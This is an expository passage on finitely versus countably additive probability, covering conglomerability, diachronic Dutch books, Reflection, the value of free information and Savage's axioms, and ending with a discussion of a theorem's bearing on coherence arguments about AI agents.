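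De Finetti had already pointed to a case known as the Borel paradox. A point is chosen at random from the surface of a globe, so that equal areas have equal probability. The region within 45 degrees of either pole covers about 29 percent of the surface, so the point has about a 29 percent chance of falling there. Great circles through the poles divide the globe, ignoring the poles themselves, and each circle has half its length in the region. If the agent treats all points of a great circle alike, the region has a probability of 50 percent given each circle, even though its overall probability is about 29 percent.

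Kolmogorov's theory avoids the mismatch by giving points near the equator more weight within each circle, because neighbouring circles are further apart there. The drawback is that the same great circle gets a uniform distribution when treated as the equator of a differently oriented globe, so the conditional probability depends on the whole partition as well as on the cell that the agent learned.

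One could defend requiring conglomerability in countable partitions but not in larger ones by appealing to the limits of measurement. Howson, discussing a related rule, observes that nobody measures a real number exactly. A measurement picks out an interval, and one can divide the line into at most countably many intervals of positive length. But a real instrument, like the three-digit display, also has a largest and a smallest reading, so this argument supports limiting the requirement to finite partitions at least as well as it supports limiting it to countable ones.

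A better reason is that all the cells of a countable partition can have positive probability. When they do, the agent's unconditional beliefs fix every conditional probability by the ratio formula, so a failure of conglomerability must be due to those beliefs. In an uncountable partition, all but countably many cells have probability zero, and one can blame a failure on how the agent chose its conditional probabilities there, as with the great circles. Countable failures are therefore harder to explain away, though this does not make them irrational. Stewart and Nielsen report that some philosophers find conglomerability compelling for partitions of every size.

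### The comparative principle

Easwaran argues for countable additivity without using bets or conditional probabilities. Under the *comparative principle*, one probability function cannot make every cell of a partition more probable than another does. Easwaran adapts an idea of Alexander Pruss: if two lotteries have the same tickets and one winner each, the second cannot give every ticket holder a better chance than the first.

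The fair infinite lottery violates the principle, because ticket $n$ has probability 0 in it and $2^{-n}$ in a lottery run by tossing a coin until it lands heads. If the cells of a countable partition have probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$ that add up to $1-d$, with $d>0$, a rival distribution can give the $n$th cell $p_n+d/2^n$. If they add up to 1, no rival distribution can raise them all, because the total would exceed 1. With uncountably many cells, a rival distribution would have to give every cell a positive probability, which is impossible. The principle therefore permits the uniform distribution over a continuum, and Easwaran concludes that it is not arbitrary to require additivity for countable partitions but not for uncountable ones.

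De Finetti could reply that the comparison between the lotteries depends on who makes it. A syndicate that owns every ticket above 1,000 is certain to win the fair lottery and almost certain to lose the other one. Easwaran thinks such reversals make the fair lottery look worse, since switching from it to the other lottery lowers the syndicate's chance of winning even though it raises the chance of each of its tickets.

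Stewart and Nielsen ask how the principle relates to conglomerability. In a countable partition with positive cells, they prove, it is equivalent to the requirement that

$$P(A)=\sum_h P(A\mid h)\,P(h)$$

for every event $A$. They call this *disintegrability*, and it implies conglomerability. An agent who accepts the coin and lottery has thus already rejected a consequence of the comparative principle, so the principle should not impress anyone on de Finetti's side. The proof is short. If a rival raises every cell, the cells' own probabilities must add up to less than 1, and the formula fails when $A$ is the certain event. If the formula fails for some $A$, the cells again add up to less than 1, and a rival can distribute the missing amount among them.

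Conglomerability does not imply disintegrability. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the natural numbers form pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ..., and some pairs are red. The even number has probability 1/3 given any pair, and the even numbers together also have probability 1/3. But they have probability 1/4 given that the pair is red and 3/8 given that it is not, where a disintegrable agent would assign 1/3 in both cases. The two errors cancel overall because red has probability 1/3. Berti and colleagues prove that, for a rich enough class of events, disintegrability is equivalent to conglomerability within every collection of cells that has positive probability, such as the red pairs.

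Stewart and Nielsen adjust the coin and lottery so that the prior probability of heads is 1/2 and its probability given $n$ is $\tfrac12+2^{-n}$, which gives 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, .... Every number drawn therefore raises the probability of heads, but the agent still satisfies the definition of conglomerability because the conditional probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2. Easwaran's wording, which forbids an event to be more probable given every cell than it is overall, would exclude this example but not the one with red pairs.

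### The reply by Seidenfeld and co-authors

Seidenfeld and colleagues object to the word "disintegrability", which Dubins and others use for an average in the form of an integral. For merely finitely additive probabilities, an integral over infinitely many cells can differ from the sum. The earlier agent, for example, gives ticket $n$ probability $\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$ and spreads the rest of its belief by an ultrafilter. Given a single ticket, any event $A$ has probability 0 or 1, and integrating these values returns exactly $P(A)$. The agent is therefore disintegrable in the usual sense, although its tickets add up to only 1/2 and it violates the comparative principle. The sum formula, applied to the certain event, requires the cells to add up to 1. In an uncountable partition this requires more than countable additivity, so there the formula and the comparative principle no longer agree.

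They also argue that the comparative principle goes beyond countable additivity if there are very many events. Suppose the number of states is the smallest uncountable infinity, each state has probability zero, and every set of states is an event. Stanisław Ulam showed in 1930 how to arrange sets of states in an array with uncountably many rows and countably many columns. The sets in any one column are disjoint, and the sets in any one row together cover all but countably many states.

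Under countable additivity, each row must contain a set of positive probability. There are more rows than columns, so some column contains uncountably many disjoint sets of positive probability. The probabilities of finitely many of these sets add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So no countably additive probability of this kind exists, and the agent has to concentrate its belief on countably many states. This constrains an agent that has opinions about every set, but not one whose events are only the Borel sets.

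They also object that no probability satisfies the principle on some systems of events, such as the system of sentences built from infinitely many basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not". They construct exclusive sentences whose total probability is as small as one likes, although only a tautology follows from every one of them. If that makes the tautology the union of these sentences, countable additivity fails for every probability on the system.

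But these sentences correspond to finite-history events, on which, as the first section showed, every finitely additive probability is countably additive. The two results are compatible because "union" means something different in each. The set of sequences that make at least one of the exclusive sentences true is not the set of all sequences, but no finite sentence describes it. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that their result depends on this difference and would not hold if the system contained infinite disjunctions. The objection has force for an agent that can believe only finite sentences, but little for one with beliefs about the infinite future.

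A last difficulty concerns null outcomes, which have probability zero. Easwaran allows that a possible null outcome may be more likely than an impossible one. Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine a coin and a random number $y$ between 0 and 1. Under $P_1$ the coin can only land heads, and under $P_2$ only tails. They group the outcomes in threes: heads with $y$, tails with $y/2$, and tails with $y/2+1/2$. Each group contains one possible outcome under $P_1$ and two under $P_2$. If more possible outcomes make a group more likely, every group is more likely under $P_2$, and the comparative principle excludes an ordinary uniform distribution. Easwaran can avoid this result by denying that null outcomes can be compared in this way across two probability functions, but then has to say which comparisons are legitimate.

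### Howson's diagnosis

In 2014 Howson accepted the fair lottery and attributed the problem to conditionalization, the rule that an agent who learns $n$ should replace $P(A)$ by $P(A\mid n)$. The argument uses Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which says that, given that a sound method will lead an agent to probability $p$ for $A$, the agent's present probability for $A$ should be $p$. An agent who plans to conditionalize in the coin and lottery case knows that it will end up certain of heads. If conditionalizing is a sound method here, Reflection requires the agent to be certain of heads now, before the fair coin is tossed. Howson thought this absurd and concluded that conditionalization is not sound in such cases.

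De Finetti noticed that other rules look better than conditionalizing before the agent learns the number. An agent that plans to bet on heads if the number is at most 10, and on tails otherwise, gives itself a probability of 2047/2048 of being right. An agent that plans to conditionalize will always bet on heads, so it gives itself a probability of 1/2. A later section discusses what such an agent should plan to do.

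In the paper published after his death, Howson called his earlier solution "a strategy of despair", because conditionalization is how Bayesian agents learn from experience. He now blamed the lottery, using the rule that a conjunction of countably many certainties must be certain. For each $n$, the agent is certain that if the number is $n$, the coin landed heads. The agent must then be certain of all these conditionals together. Since some number must come up, it is certain of heads, which contradicts the prior of 1/2.

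Howson's rule excludes certainty but still allows near-certainty. Suppose that after tails the number is $n$ with probability $0.01\cdot2^{-n}$, and the remaining 99 percent goes to a fair lottery. Every combination of coin and number has a positive probability, so this agent, like the one in the previous section, cannot violate the rule. Yet given any number, heads has probability $1/1.01$, or about 99 percent. Giving each ticket an infinitesimal probability does not avoid the problem, since heads given $n$ is then infinitely close to certain, as Howson notes, citing Pruss. Excluding these cases requires either full countable additivity or Howson's first solution.

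### Improper priors and conformal prediction

Statisticians have long used prior distributions that raise the same problem. A flat prior gives equal weight to every real value of an unknown quantity $\theta$. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it *improper*. Combined with data, it often produces a proper probability distribution for $\theta$. One can interpret the flat prior as a limit of uniform distributions over wider and wider intervals. Such a limit is finitely but not countably additive, and it gives every bounded interval probability zero.

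In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone gave a severe example of non-conglomerability. A traveller walks in unit steps north, south, east or west, unwinding a thread that he keeps taut, so stepping straight back winds it in. The unknown $\theta$ is the path of the thread at some moment. The traveller then takes one more step in a random direction, and the agent sees the resulting path $x$. Whatever $\theta$ is, at least three of the four directions lengthen the thread. But four paths could have led to $x$, and a flat prior makes them equally probable. At most one of them is shorter than $x$. So the probability that the last step lengthened the thread is at least 3/4 given each $\theta$ and at most 1/4 given each $x$.

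Defenders of finite additivity accept such results. In *A Conversation with Eugenio Regazzini* (2012), Regazzini says that some findings of Bayesian statistics look paradoxical only under Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability. He also points to *strategic* conditional probabilities, which keep the averaging property in a finitely additive setting. In Stone's example, an agent can have that property for $\theta$ or for $x$, but not both.

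A recent case comes from *conformal prediction*, a machine learning method that turns the output of any predictive model into a range that contains the next value with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The method assumes only that the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. In the simplest version, the previous $n$ values divide the number line into $n+1$ intervals, and the next value is equally likely to fall into each.

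In 1968, Bruce Hill proposed a rule for predicting the next value that is meant to hold whatever the previous values were. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) apply David Lane and William Sudderth's theorem about Hill's rule to conformal prediction. Exchangeable beliefs that follow the rule at every $n$ exist, but they are merely finitely additive and are not conglomerable.

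One previous value is enough to rule out countable additivity. Suppose $Y_2$ exceeds $Y_1$ with probability 1/2 whatever $Y_1$ is. Let $f$ be an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the average of $f(Y_1)$, which by exchangeability is also the average of $f(Y_2)$. The cases in which $Y_2$ is larger contribute $m/2$ to the average of $f(Y_1)$. By symmetry, the cases in which $Y_1$ is larger contribute $m/2$ to the average of $f(Y_2)$, so the cases in which $Y_2$ is larger contribute the other $m/2$. So $f(Y_1)$ and $f(Y_2)$ contribute equally when $Y_2$ is larger, although $f(Y_2)$ is greater in every such case. This is impossible under countable additivity, because a quantity that is positive throughout an event of positive probability must contribute a positive amount to the average.

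None of this affects the 90 percent guarantee, which holds on average over possible data sets but not necessarily for each one. Problems arise when a system stores the output as its beliefs and then updates them or uses them to plan. Datta and colleagues recommend that such a system carry forward a countably additive model and apply conformal prediction only as a final check.

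## Updating, free information and plans under finite additivity

In the coin and lottery example, heads has probability 1/2 overall but probability 1 given any number $n$. So far these conditional probabilities have only set the prices of called-off bets, but they cost the agent money once it sees the number and updates by conditionalization.

Before the draw, the agent pays 50 cents, which it considers a fair price, for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands tails. Someone then announces the number. Whatever the number is, the agent becomes certain of heads and considers the ticket worthless. It will then give the ticket back for nothing or gladly sell it for a penny, losing about 50 cents either way. Its opponent could plan both trades in advance knowing only the agent's probabilities.

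Philosophers call a series of bets like this, made at different times, a *diachronic* Dutch book. De Finetti's objection to infinite packages of bets doesn't apply here, because the agent makes only two trades. The opponent's plan covers infinitely many cases, one for each number, but only one of them arises. The argument instead has to assume that the agent's beliefs after seeing $n$ will be its present beliefs conditional on $n$.

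An agent with finitely many possible observations can conditionalize safely. Any trade it will regard as fair after observing $h$ has an expected gain of zero given $h$. Its present expectation for all these later trades is a weighted sum of finitely many zeros, so they cannot combine with bets that are fair now to produce a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Brian Skyrms with the general theorem that conditionalizing protects an agent from diachronic Dutch books. In the coin and lottery case, giving up the ticket has an expected cost of zero given each number, but the agent's present expectation for the plan "give up the ticket whatever the number is" is a loss of 50 cents.

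### The reflection principle

The agent foresees its own change of mind. This violates van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which implies that present belief should match expected future belief.

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection is open to a diachronic Dutch book. Rescorla (2016) reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers reply that Reflection is implausible, so Dutch book arguments of this type must be flawed. An agent should sometimes not defer to its future beliefs. For example, someone who knows that a drug will soon convince him that he can fly should not believe it now. But the coin and lottery agent expects to forget nothing, to observe the number correctly, and to reason by a rule that it accepts. Arntzenius and colleagues, who think that rational beliefs need not be conglomerable, accept that "bizarre violations" of Reflection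 follow.

### Foregone conclusions

In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when someone who conditionalizes can design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. They proved that this is impossible if the present probability is an average of the possible later ones, but that it can happen when beliefs are merely finitely additive.

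Countable additivity also limits what an experimenter can achieve by choosing when to stop. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that its probability ever reaches 90 percent is at most 1/9. This limit holds even if the experimenter stops as soon as it gets there, because the final probability, averaged over all outcomes, still cannot exceed 10 percent.

The agent that mixes the delayed-signal probability equally with a fair coin has no such protection. Suppose an experimenter shows it the observations one by one and stops at the first 1. The agent is certain that a 1 will come and that it will then believe the observations are fair tosses, although it now gives this hypothesis only probability 1/2. This mismatch arises only because the experiment has no deadline. While the agent waits, its probability for the delayed signal rises to 2/3 after one 0, 4/5 after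 two and 8/9 after three, and then falls to zero when the 1 appears.

The 1996 paper also criticised the statistician Michael Goldstein, whose theory of inference relies on a principle close to Reflection. Under this principle, if you are sure that you will later prefer one option to another, you should not have the opposite preference now. The coin and lottery agent violates the principle because it prefers the ticket to a penny now but knows it will prefer the penny later. Goldstein responded in *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (2001) with a geometric analysis of the paradox.

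### Paying not to know

Suppose the agent can choose either the ticket on tails or a sure 40 cents, and may look at the number for free before choosing. If it chooses now, it takes the ticket, which it values at 50 cents. If it looks first, it will consider the ticket worthless whatever number it sees, and will take the 40 cents. It would therefore pay up to 10 cents not to learn the number.

This conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent learns which of finitely many events $h$ has occurred before choosing an act $a$ with utility $u(a)$, then

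$$\max_a E[u(a)]=\max_a\sum_h P(h)\,E[u(a)\mid h]\;\le\;\sum_h P(h)\max_a E[u(a)\mid h].$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after the observation. The inequality holds because an agent who chooses after the observation can pick the best act for each $h$ separately. For countably many observations, the first equality requires countable additivity (and payoffs that are not too large). In the example, this equality fails for the ticket, which is worth 50 cents now, while the sum over the numbers is zero.

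In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask more generally when an agent would pay to avoid free information. They show that an agent who maximizes expected utility with countably additive beliefs would never pay in Good's setting, but that an agent with merely finitely additive beliefs may. Some agents who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities may also pay.

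The harm comes from how detailed the information is. If the agent sees only the three-digit display from the previous section, it keeps the ticket when the display shows "overflow", which makes tails almost certain, and takes the 40 cents otherwise.

| When the agent chooses | What it takes | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing anything | The ticket | 50 cents |
| After seeing the exact number | 40 cents, whatever the number | 40 cents |
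| After seeing the three-digit display | The ticket on overflow, otherwise 40 cents | About 70 cents |

The agent would pay up to 20 cents to see the display, and up to 30 cents to see it instead of the exact number, even though the exact number determines what the display shows.

### Committing to a plan

An agent that knows all this in advance could commit itself to a plan. De Finetti's plan of betting on heads up to 10 and on tails above it belongs to a family, which Howson reports, with one plan for each cutoff $i$. In the present example, the agent takes the 40 cents when the number is at most $i$ and keeps the ticket when it is higher. The value of this plan in dollars is

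$$0.5+0.2\,(1-2^{-i}),$$

which is 60 cents for $i=1$ and within a fiftieth of a cent of 70 for $i=10$.

There is no best plan, because a higher cutoff is always better. The agent also cannot raise the cutoff without end, because that leads to the plan of always taking the 40 cents. But a cutoff of 10 is good enough for most purposes.

If the cutoff is 10 and the number is 11, the plan requires the agent to turn down 40 cents for a ticket it now considers worthless, which it will do only if it has bound itself beforehand. Arntzenius and colleagues excuse Gabriel's loss because he cannot bind himself, and they think rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves.

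They support the excuse with a version of Eve's choice in which infinitely many advisers sit in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece of apple. Each adviser should recommend taking the piece, since the recommendation cannot affect what the others do, but their combined recommendations get Eve expelled from the Garden. One can picture the coin and lottery agent as having an adviser for each number, only one of whom it will consult. Each recommends taking the 40 cents, and none can make the others follow a better plan.

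The coin and lottery agent's commitment need not be as reliable as Eve's. Suppose Eve decides to take no more pieces, but has a one in ten million chance of lapsing at each later choice, independently of the others. She will almost certainly lapse infinitely often and lose her place in the Garden. The coin and lottery agent makes only one choice after committing itself, so a one in ten million chance of lapsing does it almost no harm.

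Meacham rejects this excuse. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to defend both finite additivity and conditionalization, because it applies to agents who do not conditionalize.

### Giving up conditionalization

In 2014 Howson recommended giving up conditionalization in such cases. An agent that did so could ignore the number and keep its probability for heads at 1/2. It would then satisfy Reflection for the coin and lose nothing on the ticket. But it would be open to another diachronic Dutch book, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first published in 1973.

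The opponent first sells the agent a contract for a dollar. If the number is not 1, the agent gets its dollar back. If the number is 1, the contract becomes a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. The price is fair because heads has probability 1 given the number 1. But if the number is 1, the agent still gives heads probability 1/2, so it then sells the ticket for 50 cents. So far it loses 50 cents if the number is 1 and nothing otherwise. The opponent also sells it a side bet that costs 12.5 cents and pays 50 cents if the number is 1. This price is fair because the number 1 has probability 1/4. The agent now loses 12.5 cents whatever happens.

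The same method works for any plan that departs from conditionalization, since every number has positive probability. An agent that will see the exact number is therefore open to a sure loss under every updating plan. If it plans to conditionalize on every number, it loses by buying and selling the ticket on tails, and if it plans to depart from conditionalization on some number, it loses through Lewis's bets on that number.

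However, the losses differ greatly in size. Suppose the agent uses de Finetti's rule to set its beliefs, becoming certain of heads if the number is 10 or lower and certain of tails if it is higher. Lewis's bets on the number 11 then cost it only 1/4096 of a dollar, and a higher cutoff would make the loss even smaller. Judged by sure losses alone, this agent does much better than one who conditionalizes and loses 50 cents. But it has to choose a cutoff in advance for each problem, and its beliefs don't determine which one.

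Van Fraassen pointed out that Lewis's strategy works only if the agent has settled in advance how it will depart from conditionalization. An agent with no updating plan gives the opponent nothing definite to exploit, but it also cannot predict its own later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Lewis's Dutch book as a sign of tension within an updating plan rather than proof that the plan is strictly irrational.

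An agent that could bind itself would also be protected against Lewis's bets, since it could commit itself not to sell the ticket on heads. If the inability to bind excuses the loss of an agent that conditionalizes, it should also excuse the loss from Lewis's bets. Someone who defends finite additivity this way cannot also use Lewis's argument to defend conditionalization.

### Finitely many signals and deadlines

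The agent could refuse to look at the number, but it would then have to recognise harmful information before seeing it, and anyone who might announce the number could charge the agent for keeping quiet. The three-digit display is a better remedy because it makes the set of possible observations finite. An agent that receives one of finitely many signals by a fixed deadline avoids all the losses that result from conditionalizing, and free information never has negative value for it.

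Without the deadline, having only finitely many distinct signals does not protect the agent from a sure loss. The agent that mixes the delayed signal with a fair coin observes only 0s and 1s, but the first 1 can come at any natural-number time. Consider a ticket that pays a dollar if a 1 comes and the very next observation after the first 1 is a 0. The ticket is certain to pay under the delayed-signal probability and has probability 1/2 of paying under fair tosses, so the agent buys it for 75 cents. Whenever the first 1 comes, the agent becomes certain that the tosses are fair and sells the ticket for 50 cents, losing 25 cents. If no 1 ever comes, the ticket never pays and the agent loses the full 75 cents.

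The opponent must be willing to wait indefinitely. If it has to buy the ticket back by step 100, there is about an even chance that no 1 will have appeared by then. In that case, the agent would value the ticket at almost a dollar and would make a profit of nearly 25 cents by selling it back.

Discounting the future can replace a deadline. Suppose that an agent values a dollar one step later at 99 cents now, that it can gain or lose at most a dollar at each step, and that its payoffs depend only on its observations and actions up to that step. Everything after step 2,000 then changes a plan's value by less than a thousandth of a cent. By looking far enough ahead, we can calculate the value of any plan to any desired accuracy from the probabilities of finite-history events. If the agent has finitely many possible observations at each step, these probabilities are countably additive, as the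 first section showed. The agent therefore values every plan exactly as a countably additive agent with the same finite predictions does.

For example, this agent would pay only about 24 cents for the ticket that the undiscounted agent buys for 75 cents. The delayed signal adds nothing to the price because it comes later than any given step, so the agent discounts the payoff almost to zero.

### Trusting a later self

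Models of ideal agents often treat an agent's later self as a better-informed version of its present self. The agent can then postpone decisions, collect free evidence first, and expect its later choices to agree with the plan it would make now. For an agent who conditionalizes, this depends on its present expectations being averages of its later ones. A model that allows merely finitely additive beliefs can still assume this averaging if there is a deadline or suitable discounting. Otherwise the modeler has to specify what the agent can commit to. If the coin and lottery agent could rewrite its updating rule before the draw, it would replace conditionalization with a cutoff, and would then see a reason to rewrite the rule again with a higher cutoff.

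Agents who start with the same beliefs and see different evidence can fail in a similar way. Suppose that in Lévy's two-number example from the previous section, one agent sees only the first number and another sees only the second. Each becomes certain that the number it has not seen is larger, so each accepts a bet that wins one dollar if that number is larger and loses two dollars otherwise. At most one of them can be right, so together they lose at least a dollar.

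Arntzenius and colleagues describe a dartboard that has the same effect on two countably additive agents, Hansel and Gretel. Almost all of every vertical line is black, and almost all of every horizontal line is white. Hansel learns which vertical line the dart hit and bets on black, while Gretel learns which horizontal line it hit and bets on white. Such a board exists given the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets. But its black region is too irregular to have an area, so before the throw neither agent has an ordinary probability for black. In Lévy's example, by contrast, "the second number is larger" is a simple event with a definite prior probability.

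Countable additivity guarantees that an agent can trust its later self only if payoffs are also limited. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery ticket, $A$, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 or more dollars, with probabilities that fall slowly enough to make its expected value infinite. A second ticket, $B$, is worth twice as much as $A$ with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that $B$ is worth two dollars if $A$ is worth one. Given any value of $A$, the agent expects $B$ to be worth at least 8/7 as much, so it pays a cent to exchange $A$ for $B$. But the tickets are symmetric, so given any value of $B$, the agent expects $A$ to be worth more by the same margin and pays another cent to change back. It ends up with its original ticket and two cents less.

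## Preferences that yield probabilities: Savage's axioms and dominance

De Finetti derived an agent's probabilities from the prices at which it would bet. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage started from less, assuming only that an agent prefers some courses of action to others. He proved that if these preferences satisfy seven postulates, the agent chooses as if it had probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes and were maximizing expected utility. These probabilities are finitely additive, but Savage's other assumptions usually prevent them from being countably additive. As a result, the agent can be indifferent between two acts even when one is better whatever happens.

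### From preferences to probabilities

In Savage's theory, an *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) discusses Savage's example. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and John must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
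| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |

In plain words, the postulates are:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
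3. If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers to receive the better one on any event that is not null.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. If the agent strictly prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, one can divide the states into finitely many events so that substituting that outcome in either act, on any one of these events, leaves the preference unchanged.
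7. If an act is at least as good as every outcome that a second act might yield, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at most as good".

If the agent prefers a bet that pays a prize if $A$ occurs to one that pays the same prize if $B$ occurs, Savage took this to mean that it considers $A$ more probable. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, distinguishes two ways of understanding this step. Constructivists, including Savage, hold that having such beliefs is just having the preferences. Realists hold that the beliefs exist independently of the preferences, which only help us measure them.

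To turn the comparisons into numbers, Savage used the sixth postulate to divide the states into $n$ events that are almost equally probable, meaning that any $r$ of them are together no more probable than any $r+1$. The average probability over all choices of $r+1$ events is $(r+1)/n$, so the least probable choice has at most that probability. Any $r$ of the events therefore have a total probability of at most $(r+1)/n$, and by similar reasoning at least $(r-1)/n$. By comparing an event with unions of these events for larger and larger $n$, one can find its probability to any accuracy.

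De Finetti had instead assumed that one can divide the states into exactly equal parts. Savage feared that such a postulate would seem "flagrantly ad hoc", though an agent convinced that some coin is fair would satisfy it. Liu concludes that Savage could not consistently use the fair infinite lottery to argue against countable additivity, because Savage's theory does not rely on uniform distributions. But with countably many states, Savage's postulates lead to something very like the lottery.

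### Why every state becomes null

Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, traces the failure of countable additivity to two of Savage's assumptions. The first is the sixth postulate, which lets one divide the states into finitely many events, each as improbable as one likes. The second is the *universal domain*, in which every set of states is an event and every function from states to outcomes is an act.

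Suppose there are countably many states. For any $\varepsilon>0$, one can divide them into finitely many events, each with probability below $\varepsilon$. Every state belongs to one of these events, so its probability is also below $\varepsilon$. Since this holds for every $\varepsilon>0$, each state has probability 0. The probabilities of the states then add up to 0, although their union has probability 1.

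If there are uncountably many states, every state can be null without violating countable additivity, as in the uniform distribution over the points between 0 and 1. The difficulty is giving every set of states a probability. Ulam's array, from the section on non-conglomerability, rules this out for a countably additive probability if every state is null and the number of states is the smallest uncountable infinity. If the continuum hypothesis is true, there are exactly that many real numbers. The axiom of constructibility, a stronger assumption that admits only sets built up in stages by definitions, rules out such probabilities for every infinite set of states.

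Neither assumption follows from the usual axioms of set theory. Without them, a countably additive probability on all sets of real numbers may exist, but Liu explains that if one does, there must be a weakly inaccessible infinity no larger than the continuum. One can also give up the full axiom of choice, as in Solovay's model, where every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. But as the first section noted, in that model no probability for the fair infinite lottery covers every set of numbers, so Savage's theorem could not yield one for countably many states.

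### Better in every state, but not in expectation

Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3, …, each of them null, and that utility equals dollars for amounts up to two dollars. Act $A$ pays 1 dollar in every state. Act $B$ pays $1+1/n$ dollars in state $n$, so it pays more than $A$ whichever state obtains. For any $k$, the first $k$ states have a total probability of zero, and in all the others $B$ pays less than $1+1/k$. Therefore

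$$1\;\le\;E[B]\;\le\;0\cdot 2+1\cdot\Bigl(1+\frac1k\Bigr).$$

This holds for every $k$, so $E[B]=1$, and the agent is indifferent between $A$ and $B$.

Stinchcombe grants that this is a paradox but calls it "not very much dominance", because for any positive amount, $B$'s advantage is below it with probability 1. But the agent knows that some numbered state will obtain, and that $B$ will pay a definite positive amount more in that state.

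In 1993 the decision theorist Peter Wakker considered an act that pays $1/n$ in state $n$ and another that pays $1/(n+1)$. Both have an expected value of zero, so the agent values neither more than receiving nothing. Wakker proved that Savage's axioms usually lead to violations of *strict stochastic dominance*. Under this principle, one act is better than another if it is at least as likely to pay more than any given threshold, and more likely to pay more than some threshold. In the first example, $B$ is certain to pay more than a dollar and $A$ is certain not to, and the two acts are equally likely to exceed every other threshold.

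These examples need infinitely many outcomes. If there are only finitely many, there is a smallest positive difference in utility between outcomes. An act that is never worse than another, and is better throughout an event of positive probability, then has a higher expected utility by at least that difference times the event's probability. But if infinitely many outcomes have different utilities, an agent with countably many states cannot avoid the problem. Savage's postulates imply that utilities are bounded, so some sequence of outcomes has utilities that steadily rise or fall towards a limit. One act can yield the $n$th of these outcomes in state $n$, and the other act the next one. The difference in utility between the two acts then shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, as in Wakker's example.

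If the agent broke the tie in favour of $B$ but otherwise maximized expected utility, it would violate the sixth postulate. However one divides the states into finitely many events, at least one event has positive probability. If $B$ is changed to pay nothing on that event, its expected value falls below 1, and the agent prefers $A$. So there is no finite division under which the strict preference for $B$ survives every such substitution.

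### The theorem of 2026 and coherence arguments about AI

The LessWrong post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents a general theorem that its author proved with Jingni Yang in 2026. For every preference on the universal domain that satisfies Savage's postulates, there are two acts with the same expected utility, even though one is never worse than the other and is better throughout an event of positive probability. The proof assumes constructibility if there are uncountably many states.

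The theorem needs an event of positive probability that can be divided into countably many null events $E_1,E_2,\dots$. Improving an act by $1/n$ on each $E_n$ then leaves its expected utility unchanged. A failure of countable additivity alone does not guarantee such an event. The earlier agent that gives ticket $n$ probability $\tfrac12\cdot2^{-n}$ and spreads the rest of its belief by an ultrafilter still always prefers an act that is better in every state, because every state has positive probability. (It violates the sixth postulate, since ticket 1 cannot be divided into less probable parts.)

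With countably many states, the states themselves are such null events. With the smallest uncountable number of states, the argument from Ulam's array shows that suitable events exist. The argument uses countable additivity only to infer that countable unions of null events are null, so some countable union of null events must not be null. For larger sets of states, the post relies on constructibility to exclude the very large infinities at which this kind of reasoning could fail.

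The theorem does not provide a money pump. The agent's preferences contain no cycles, and it will not pay to exchange $B$ for $A$. It is indifferent between making the exchange for nothing and refusing. An opponent could make it strictly willing to accept a loss of $1/n$ dollars in state $n$ by adding a payment of one cent, but the agent would then come out ahead in every state after the hundredth, so the loss would not be certain.

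The post applies the theorem to *coherence arguments* about AI. According to these arguments, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will choose dominated strategies or let others exploit it, so pressure to avoid such losses should push advanced AI systems towards maximizing expected utility. The post cites Eliezer Yudkowsky for the claim that coherence secures dominance, and Shah and Thornley for earlier objections. Its own objection is that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still fail to prefer a dominating act.

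The theorem undermines only the claim that agents that satisfy the axioms always respect dominance. It leaves open whether violating the axioms leads to dominated choices, so an advocate of coherence arguments could accept the theorem and still maintain that agents that violate the axioms do worse. The post's author describes the implications for AI as speculative, including the possibility of someone steering an agent into dominated trades while it carries out a plan.

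In the comments, a reader asked whether the problem persists under countable additivity if the class of events is restricted. The author agreed that the theorem does not apply there, but thought the universal domain was important because a general AI should be able to evaluate all acts. This is a demanding requirement, since infinitely many states and two outcomes already give uncountably many acts, more than there are finite descriptions.

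### Prizes whose value does not vary

Seidenfeld and Schervish had raised a deeper difficulty for Savage and de Finetti in 1983, in *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book*. They argued that three claims cannot all be true:

- Coherent belief reduces to rational preference, so that avoiding a Dutch book is the test of coherence.
- Merely finitely additive probabilities are coherent.
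- A rational agent's preferences need not include any prizes whose value is the same in every state.

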